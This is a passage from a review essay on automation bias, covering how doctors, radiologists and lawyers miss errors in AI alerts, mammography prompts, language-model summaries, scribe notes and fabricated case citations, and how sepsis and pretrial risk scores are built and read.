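The software also recorded when students opened the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) uses those records for the six cases in which nobody interrupted the student. Students who consulted the reference spent 34% of their time in it when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct. Fewer students opened the page on the dangerous drug when the software failed to warn about it than when they worked without alerts. Because the same students worked under all three conditions, differences between careful and careless people can't explain the drop, and the alerts seem to have replaced part of the students' checking.

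Opening the right page didn't always prevent errors. When the alerts were wrong, 46% of students who opened the page on the dangerous drug still missed the danger, and 45.9% of those who opened the page that contradicted a false alert still left out the safe drug.

These figures resemble the "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in the space-capsule experiments by Manzey and colleagues, but the software wasn't the only cause of the errors. Without alerts, 35% of the students who opened the right page still missed the danger. Perhaps they skimmed the page or didn't understand how it applied to the patient. Students who avoided omission errors spent slightly more of their time in the reference than those who made them (28.4% against 24.7%), so a longer check probably works better.

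Students also overrode the warning and prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of the cases with correct alerts. Some explained that the patient already took it regularly, with comments such as "patient usual dose". Experienced doctors often override alerts for the same reason and are right to, but here the drug was unsafe however long the patient had taken it.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

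Medical students know little about prescribing, so their errors may be a poor guide to how specialists perform. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists with varying experience. They read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

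| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists is one of the largest effects in this literature. But nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the drop combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, as in the trial of AI-trained physicians. Some of the gap may also come from differences in difficulty, because each radiologist saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms. A wrong category also doesn't always change the patient's care, since two neighbouring categories can both mean that she goes home.

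The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes as far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. At that rate, the overall accuracy of the inexperienced radiologists would be

0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8% = 61.7%.

If the suggestions were wrong 2% of the time and the radiologists responded the same way, their accuracy would be 78.5%. The experiment didn't measure how accurate they are without suggestions, so we don't know whether that would be an improvement. If they were right 70% of the time unaided, any system that was wrong less than about 16% of the time would improve their accuracy.

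The system's frequent errors gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious, so they might follow an isolated error from a more reliable system even more readily. But they also knew that no patient depended on their answers, and they might check a real mammogram more carefully. Sánchez seems right to conclude that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening.

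### Real software and the cancers it missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, ran a smaller experiment with commercial AI software. Ten readers from the British national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with AI prompts. The researchers had chosen the mammograms to include 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms that it raised.

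On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, even though they had already seen these mammograms once, which should if anything have helped them. The result agrees with what Alberdi and colleagues found with much older software, and it does not depend on comparing different groups of readers.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women when the AI had wrongly marked something, compared with 21% when working alone, which is the opposite of what automation bias would produce. The software displayed a suspicion score with each prompt, and readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the prompts had scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it when working alone, but only two did with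 the AI.

The readers may also have become less willing to call anyone back by the second round, which would lower both their cancer detection and their false alarms. The experiment can't rule this out because the unaided round always came first.

Eye tracking suggests that the readers also looked a little less. They fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second when the AI had missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why the number of cancers they detected fell by almost half. Readers probably also looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless.

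### Labels that patients' recoveries contradicted

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who follow wrong advice discover the error from their patients' outcomes. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each dealt with 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and saw immediately whether the patient recovered.

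The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug helped both kinds of patient equally. In the second, it helped nobody.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
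| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about ten fewer of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, so about five fewer patients recovered. Only the 105 physicians in this experiment rated the AI's reliability. After seeing all 60 patients, they gave it an average of 3.65 out of 5, somewhat above neutral. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely their treatment decisions followed the labels.

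However, the average physician in the first experiment treated only 27 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 others. In groups that small, observed recovery rates will differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance, even when the true rates are equal. A physician who began with reasonable confidence in the AI therefore did not have enough data to reject the labels outright.

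The physicians' belief in the useless drug is harder to defend. The average physician in the second experiment saw about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones, and the two groups recovered at the same rate, which is fairly good evidence against a large effect. In both experiments, the ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have judged the drug by those recoveries without comparing them with recoveries among untreated patients. People can make that mistake without an AI, but the labels made it easier here by discouraging physicians from leaving "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

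These experiments had no comparison group that worked without labels or with labels from a human expert. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among members of the public who were not told that the labels came from an AI, so the AI attribution may have mattered little. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring could be sensible for physicians who know nothing else about a disease and are trained to follow established classifications. They argue, reasonably, that the physicians should still have taken the recoveries into account when rating the drug.

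### The Swedish screening trial

The experiments on wrong advice concentrate on cases where software fails. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that also counted its successes. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

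Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. These results already include any harm from automation bias, since the radiologists saw the AI's marks and worked under ordinary conditions.

The 80.5% sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the "interval cancers" that came to light later, before the next screening or within two years. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, but interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light during those two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing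 so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis.

Screening programmes have also detected more cancers with AI in routine use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while false positives fell. In Germany, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, and about the same number of women were called back. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports rates of 5.70 with AI and 5.01 without for a Korean programme in which one radiologist reads each mammogram. None of these comparisons was randomised, so the Swedish trial remains the best evidence.

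### How a net benefit can include large errors

Suppose 100 women with breast cancer attend screening, and the AI marks 90 of the cancers and misses ten. The table uses the fall in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues measured on missed cancers. The other figures were chosen to match the totals in the Swedish trial.

| Cancers | Number | Found without AI | Found with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
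| AI marks the cancer | 90 | 67 | 77 | +10 |
| AI misses the cancer | 10 | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 81 | +7 |

Radiologists in this example miss more than half of the cancers that the AI fails to mark, though they would have found most of them without the AI. Screening with the AI still finds seven more cancers in total, because the AI marks nine times as many cancers as it misses. Assuming the same effects on radiologists, the AI would do more harm than good only if it missed more than about a quarter of all cancers.

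The real share of missed cancers may differ from 10%, and the fall in sensitivity may be smaller in routine screening than in a test set full of difficult cases. The table shows only that the two findings are compatible. In it, ten women benefit from the AI, but three others have a missed cancer that a radiologist would have found without it.

This benefit is less certain when the software proposes a full diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The physicians with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access apparently failed to benefit from a model that outscored them.

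Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check advice may explain the contrast with mammography. A radiologist can check a mark on an X-ray by looking at that spot, but a physician checking a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. This is plausible, though the trial did not test it, and physicians may use today's much stronger models differently.

### Experience

Experience partly protected the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Similarly, less experienced general practitioners changed their prescriptions more often in the 2014 experiment.

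The British readers, however, lost 32 points of sensitivity despite a median of 14 years' experience, and the early mammography software harmed the best readers' performance most. PSQH describes the evidence on experience as conflicting.

The kind of error may explain some of the conflict. When the software makes a wrong suggestion, an experienced radiologist is more likely to have a firm opinion of her own that contradicts it. When the software fails to mark an abnormality, she has no suggestion to dispute, and her skill helps only if she searches the whole image herself. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of error across levels of experience using the same software.

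Experience with the software, as distinct from experience in the job, may reduce a doctor's skill. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began to use AI that points out growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. When they worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the study is only an early warning. If the effect is real, it complicates the no-aid test, because doctors who are used to an aid may do worse without it than they did before they had it.

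### Workload and time pressure

Goddard and her co-authors list workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that affect automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* likewise says that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable and they are handling several tasks at once at the end of a shift. Much of the evidence comes from studies outside medicine, such as the flight simulations.

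Lyell and colleagues tested two of these conditions. Some cases included more drugs and more facts about the patient, and in others the software interrupted the students with a dose calculation. Neither change affected how often the students followed wrong alerts or missed dangers.

The test was weak, however. Without alerts, students missed about as many dangers in the longer cases as in the shorter ones, so the added length may not have made the task much harder. After an interruption, the half-finished prescription was still on the screen to remind students where they had stopped, a reminder that a nurse or doctor doesn't have when a colleague calls them away to another patient.

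In the later analysis of the experiment, students who missed dangerous drugs had a lower mental load than those who caught them, the reverse of what one would expect if they had been overwhelmed. This fits the idea that they made less effort because they trusted the alerts, though they may also have found the cases easy because they hadn't noticed the problem.

There is even less direct evidence on time pressure in medicine, and the ten-second limit in the pathology experiment had mixed effects. Software can also create time pressure. According to AuntMinnie, the British readers took a median of 25 seconds to read a mammogram with no prompts and 34 seconds to read one with four or more. An aid that marks many harmless spots therefore takes time that readers could spend looking for the cancers it missed.

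## Summaries and drafts written by language models

Doctors and lawyers increasingly start from text that a language model has written, such as a summary of a patient's record, a reply to a patient or part of a legal brief. They should check it before they use or sign it, but omissions are much harder to find than invented statements.

### Why omissions are hard to find

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that every statement in a summary can be true while a decision, quantity or condition that the reader needs is missing. Such omissions can be harder to check for than false statements. For example, a model might summarise the record of a man whose jaw aches when he climbs stairs. His doctor can check a false entry for warfarin by searching the record for the word, but if the summary leaves out that climbing stairs brings on the ache, it gives her no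 term to search for.

Reading times give a rough idea of how long it takes to check a summary against the whole record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had seven general practitioners write 70 imaginary patient records, each covering ten consultations, and read one another's. The median reading time was 7 minutes 8 seconds, and a standard British appointment lasts ten minutes. GPT-4, asked for roughly 100 words, summarised a record in about 16 seconds. The table assumes that a doctor needs 30 seconds to read 100 words and 20 seconds to look up one statement.

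| What the doctor reads | Time | Faults she can find |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 30 s | Statements that look implausible |
| The summary, looking up three statements | 1 min 30 s | Inventions among those three |
| The summary and the whole record | 7 min 38 s | Inventions and omissions |

Reading only the summary saves her 6 minutes 38 seconds compared with reading the record. Checking the summary against the full record takes 30 seconds longer than reading the record alone. If she checks it against a random half of the record, and only one line mentions the stairs, she has an even chance of missing that line.

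A doctor does better if she knows what to look for. If she already suspects heart disease, she can search the record for "stairs" or "exertion" as easily as for "warfarin". But if the summary leaves out the mention of stairs, she loses her main reason to suspect heart disease.

Language models also have difficulty noticing omissions when they check each other's work, even though reading the source takes them little time. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model with the transcript of a consultation would score a correct note above a copy with one error. Eight versions of the checker did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

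The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the correct ones. Better results are possible, since Fox and colleagues ran the eight basic checkers without allowing step-by-step reasoning, and a model from another company did somewhat better. Still, the results show that asking a checker whether anything is missing is a poor way to find omissions.

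### Faulty replies to patients

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how well doctors review AI-generated drafts. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with a draft reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians missed an average of two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician corrected all four.

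Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four AI-drafted messages that contained errors. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians caught that error.

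Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. But at least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Making people edit a draft therefore doesn't guarantee that they check it.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. This explanation matches the cockpit research, but the study didn't test it by varying the share of faulty drafts.

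The study is small, with 20 physicians and four errors. The results show that review by a doctor is a weak safeguard against errors in a draft. Because nobody wrote replies without a draft, they don't show that drafts make replies worse. Some of the physicians might have given outdated vaccination advice or missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

Fox and colleagues note that these physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The physicians had each patient's message in front of them, so they could see an omitted symptom without reading years of notes. Omissions from a chart summary may be harder to catch.

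Doctors may also treat drafts differently at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilot programs, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they did use. Drafts that doctors ignore can't mislead them or save them time.

### What the summaries leave out

At the University of California, San Diego, ten physicians tried a tool that summarises the notes in a patient's record. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed their comments on 147 summaries. The physicians praised a summary 71 times, reported missing information 46 times and reported an invented or otherwise false statement 5 times. They probably overlooked some omissions, so the true gap between omissions and false statements may be larger.

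One of the false statements concerned a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. In the discussion, Kahl and colleagues write that the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", but they also print the physician's comment, which describes the reverse, with "severe" in the cardiology note and "moderate" in the summary. Overstating the disease could lead to needless treatment, while understating it could delay a valve replacement. A doctor who had a reason to check the cardiology note could find either error.

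The tool used the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and could process so little text that it sometimes summarised only two notes. Current models can process far more, which should prevent omissions caused by that limit. It won't prevent all omissions, because the tool also left out facts from notes it had processed, such as that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

An older study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4 shorten 100 emergency notes from about 800 words to 235. Reviewers found that 47% of the summaries omitted something relevant and 42% contained invented information. But the most common inventions filled gaps where the researchers had removed identifying details, a problem that wouldn't arise with a complete record. Most errors had little potential for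 harm, averaging 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. One exception was a summary that attributed a patient's symptoms to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

The number of omissions a study finds also depends on what its reviewers consider important. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written accounts of hospital stays. They agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 accounts, but on only 71 of the 141 omissions that at least one of them considered meaningful. A summary that satisfies one doctor can seem incomplete to another, partly because they want it for different purposes.

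### Comparisons with doctors' own summaries

Doctors' summaries also have gaps, so an omission rate for AI summaries doesn't by itself show whether they are worse. Fox and colleagues used AI auditors to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. No human confirmed these findings, and a good note may leave things out deliberately. Three other studies asked clinicians to rate AI and human summaries of the same patients without knowing who had written which. These are the study by Shemtob and colleagues, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), and *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026).

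| Study | Summaries compared | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shemtob and colleagues | 70 pairs, general practice records | AI omitted less | Clinicians slightly ahead, 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10 |
| Golchini and colleagues | 99 pairs, one sentence each, emergency patients | AI ahead, 3.69 to 3.25 out of 5 | Raters preferred AI in 50 cases and the physician in 38 |
| Mehri and colleagues | 292 pairs, hospital discharge summaries | Physicians ahead, 5.0 to 4.5 out of 5 | Equal, 14 out of 15 each |

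AI roughly matched the clinicians, though each comparison has a weakness. In the first, raters correctly guessed the author about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have affected their scores. In the second, raters judged accuracy only against the notes given to the model. The emergency physicians had also spoken to their patients, so anything they learned that way could look like an error.

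In the Dutch discharge study, both raters trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries for routine use but only 85.3% of the AI's, even though the two sets scored equally. The AI's summaries were more concise but less complete, and these differences cancelled out when the ratings were added up. A doctor taking over a patient may reasonably care more about a missing instruction than about a few extra sentences.

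All three studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old. Today's models probably write better summaries, so the case for using them may be stronger than these results suggest.

### Good summaries and unwary readers

Better summaries don't necessarily leave readers with fewer undetected faults. Suppose 20% of doctors' summaries have a serious fault, and readers catch half of these because they know their colleagues write in a hurry. That leaves 10% of summaries with an undetected fault. If AI cuts the share of faulty summaries to 10% but readers stop checking, 10% still have an undetected fault. The blinded studies measured only the quality of the summaries. Their raters had the source material and were looking for faults, unlike a busy doctor with patients waiting.

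*CARE* (2026) comes closer to measuring what readers notice. Three clinicians read source texts alongside AI summaries, marked important sentences that the summaries had left out, and edited the summaries. In some reviews, software flagged possible omissions. The clinicians found more omissions themselves with the flags, by about 10 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their edits lowered the omission rate, as measured by another model, by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. Reviewing therefore helps somewhat, at least when reviewers have time to read the source.

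There is less evidence on how these texts affect people's decisions. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), which is about financial texts, cites an experiment in which text generated by language models changed what people chose to buy. It also cites a study by Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of scientific papers often leave out the limits on a finding, making it sound more general than it is. For example, a summary might tell a doctor that a drug works but omit that the result applies only to patients under 60. The doctor could not catch this omission by looking for false statements in the summary.

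Experiments that plant faults in summaries don't always include omissions. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) embedded eleven altered facts in a chatbot's instructions and had participants summarise an article with the chatbot's help. This design can show whether people catch false statements, but not whether they would notice a missing fact.

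*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which some physicians received an AI-generated report about a patient before the consultation. Their clinical notes were practically indistinguishable from those of physicians who had no report, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is somewhat reassuring, because the physicians evidently didn't copy the reports wholesale, but comparing all the notes together can't show what happened when a report was wrong.

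A direct test of whether omissions in summaries cause harm would randomly give clinicians the full record, a sound summary, or a summary with one important fact removed, and then compare their treatment decisions. It should limit their time, since the summary's main advantage is speed. No such experiment on clinicians seems to have appeared in 2026, so the harm is still inferred from how hard omissions are to find.

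### Notes written from a recorded consultation

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The doctor who signs it is better able to catch errors than someone reading a chart summary, because she can compare the draft with her memory of the conversation. That comparison becomes less reliable as her memory fades, and the next doctor to read the note can't make it because they weren't there.

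AI scribes may reduce the copying that fills many hospital notes with old text. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 14 emergency departments where clinicians could choose to use one. Copied text appeared in 9.4% of the notes written with the scribe and 18.3% of the others. But clinicians used the scribe for only 8.6% of notes, and may have picked patients whose notes needed little copying anyway.

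The clinicians spent about as long editing a scribe's draft as revising a note of their own. They may have found little to correct in the drafts, or they may have checked them no more carefully than their own writing. The editing times alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The drafts contain errors often enough that checking them matters. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 notes before any clinician edited them. They found at least one verified failure in 31% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. AI models did most of the verification, but two clinicians who reviewed samples upheld 32 of 33 findings.

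That 31% depends heavily on the standard applied. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79% of suspected errors rather than 9%. This makes it hard to interpret another result they cite, from a scribe vendor's study of 385 consultations. In that study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed three quarters of the errors, or the software may have counted many that didn't matter.

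Little is known about how many errors remain in a note after a doctor signs it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Fox and colleagues, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes, rated 356 of them, and reported accidental omissions in 18% of those they rated. That figure includes only the omissions they noticed. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients had described.

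An error that survives review can spread through later summaries. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added unsupported possible diagnoses to patients' records and had a language model summarise the records. A clinician confirmed that 14 of the additions in a small sample were unsupported. Seven of these reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician judged that five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Human readers also repeat colleagues' diagnoses, and the study didn't compare them with the model.

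### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs that cite court decisions invented by a language model, though these errors are among the easiest to check. In one New York case, the judge observed that manually checking any of the false citations would have "instantly" exposed it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports.

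Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a fabricated citation got past several experienced lawyers. A partner with eleven years' experience had used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. She told the court she knew that AI could make things up but hadn't realised it could invent cases, although another court had also sanctioned her over at least 12 invalid citations. Other partners reviewed her work, as she had expected, but the lead lawyer didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review.

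The firm had once required approval before anyone used AI in a brief, but by then it required only that the user review the output meticulously, so nobody else had a clear duty to check it. The opposing lawyers found the invented case when they answered the brief, and later identified 14 citations that didn't support what the brief claimed. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000.

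Ignorance explains little of this, since several of the firm's lawyers, including the one who wrote the passage, had published articles on the dangers of unverified AI. Shared responsibility explains more of it, because the drafter relied on the reviewers and the lead lawyer left the citations to whoever had drafted them. The same thing can happen with a junior colleague's passage, but a colleague is much less likely to supply a complete citation to a case that doesn't exist.

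Some lawyers have also used AI to check their drafts. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases cited, 14 didn't exist. He filed more false citations after the court had questioned the first ones, and his client lost the case by default. Confirming that all 60 cases existed would have taken him two hours, at two minutes each, which was plainly worthwhile under the rule for when to check.

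The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk in Louisiana found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more false or distorted quotations. This is a stronger example of automation bias than the Illinois case because the lawyer had just seen clear evidence that Claude's quotations were unreliable, while the Illinois reviewers may not have known that a machine had written the passage.

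According to Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court documents with AI fabrications, and it contained 1,870 cases by 11 August 2026. The cases include filings by people representing themselves. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have written with AI and checked properly, so the total can't show how often checking fails.

The database also depends on someone noticing the error. An opposing lawyer or a judge who looks up an invented case finds at once that it doesn't exist. Sugar describes a subtler risk, an AI summary that omits one part of a multi-part legal test. A busy lawyer may find such a summary persuasive, and even if she looks up every case it cites, she won't discover the omission unless she also reads the test itself.

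## Risk scores and automated assessments used by officials and analysts

Many officials see a risk score before they decide what to do about someone. A judge may have one for a defendant awaiting trial, and a child-protection worker may have one for a family that a teacher has reported. The score usually estimates the chance of a future event, so the official can't check it by looking harder at the case. In field studies, officials use scores selectively and often override them, though not always for good reasons.

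### How developers make a sepsis score

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, released a program that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. To make such a score, developers choose an outcome to predict, gather the records of past patients, and fit a formula that weights each fact by how well it predicted the outcome. Epic's first version used logistic regression, which adds up the weighted facts:

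log odds of sepsis = constant + weight₁ × fact₁ + weight₂ × fact₂ + …

For example, a weight of 0.7 for a fast pulse would double a patient's estimated odds of sepsis, whatever else was in the record.

Hospital records don't state when a patient's sepsis began, so Epic used stand-ins. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic treated billing codes as evidence that a patient had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill inconsistently, and clinicians miss some cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the program, objected that it predicted only the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The formula also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a high score could partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion of sepsis.

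Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues published an independent test in 2021 covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert, and a higher cut-off produces fewer alerts but may miss patients (MedCity News, 2021). The researchers used a cut-off of 6.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
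|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

About 7% of all patients had sepsis, compared with 12% of those with an alert and 5% of those without one. The program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, but only one for every 38 patients with an alert.

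Researchers often summarize a score's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the 2021 test found 0.63. Singh attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which he considered wrong for patients and hospitals, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

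### The second version and its cut-offs

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original in the same systems. So the 2021 result no longer fairly describes Epic's current product. But in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new version.

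Most alerts are still false. At cut-offs that caught 60% of patients with sepsis, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

Those figures count a patient as flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the cut-off, and some patients have hundreds of scores. A nurse looking at one high score wants to know what is likely to happen next. Sepsis began within four hours after only 2% to 4% of scores above the cut-off. The AUC also depends on how scores are counted, and was between 0.75 and 0.86 when Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis began in the next four hours.

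The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 25 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. A nurse who moved between them would have to relearn what counts as a high score. A cut-off also exaggerates small differences. Two patients in Atlanta with scores of 36 and 38 have much the same risk, but only the second would trigger an alert.

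### Uncertainty and facts outside the model

Suppose a formula assigns two people the same 20% risk. The first resembles 10,000 people in the old records, of whom 2,000 had the outcome. The second resembles only ten, of whom two had it. By standard statistical methods, the first person's risk is probably between 19% and 21%, while the second's could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. An official who sees only "20%" for both cannot tell which estimate deserves more weight.

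A score also leaves out any information that nobody has entered yet. Epic considers its new sepsis score unreliable during a patient's first hour unless blood count results are available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met its definition in that first hour without a blood count. A doctor who took the lack of an alert as reassurance about one of these patients would be relying on a score that wasn't yet reliable.

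Some risk scores leave out relevant facts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of child abuse and neglect using government records about the family, such as earlier reports, criminal cases and use of public services. It doesn't use what the caller has just said. If a caller describes a frightening scene involving a family the authorities have never dealt with, the score may be low even though the child is in danger.

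### Judges and pretrial scores

American courts use pretrial scores to estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because police don't catch every offender and sometimes arrest innocent people. The records also don't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

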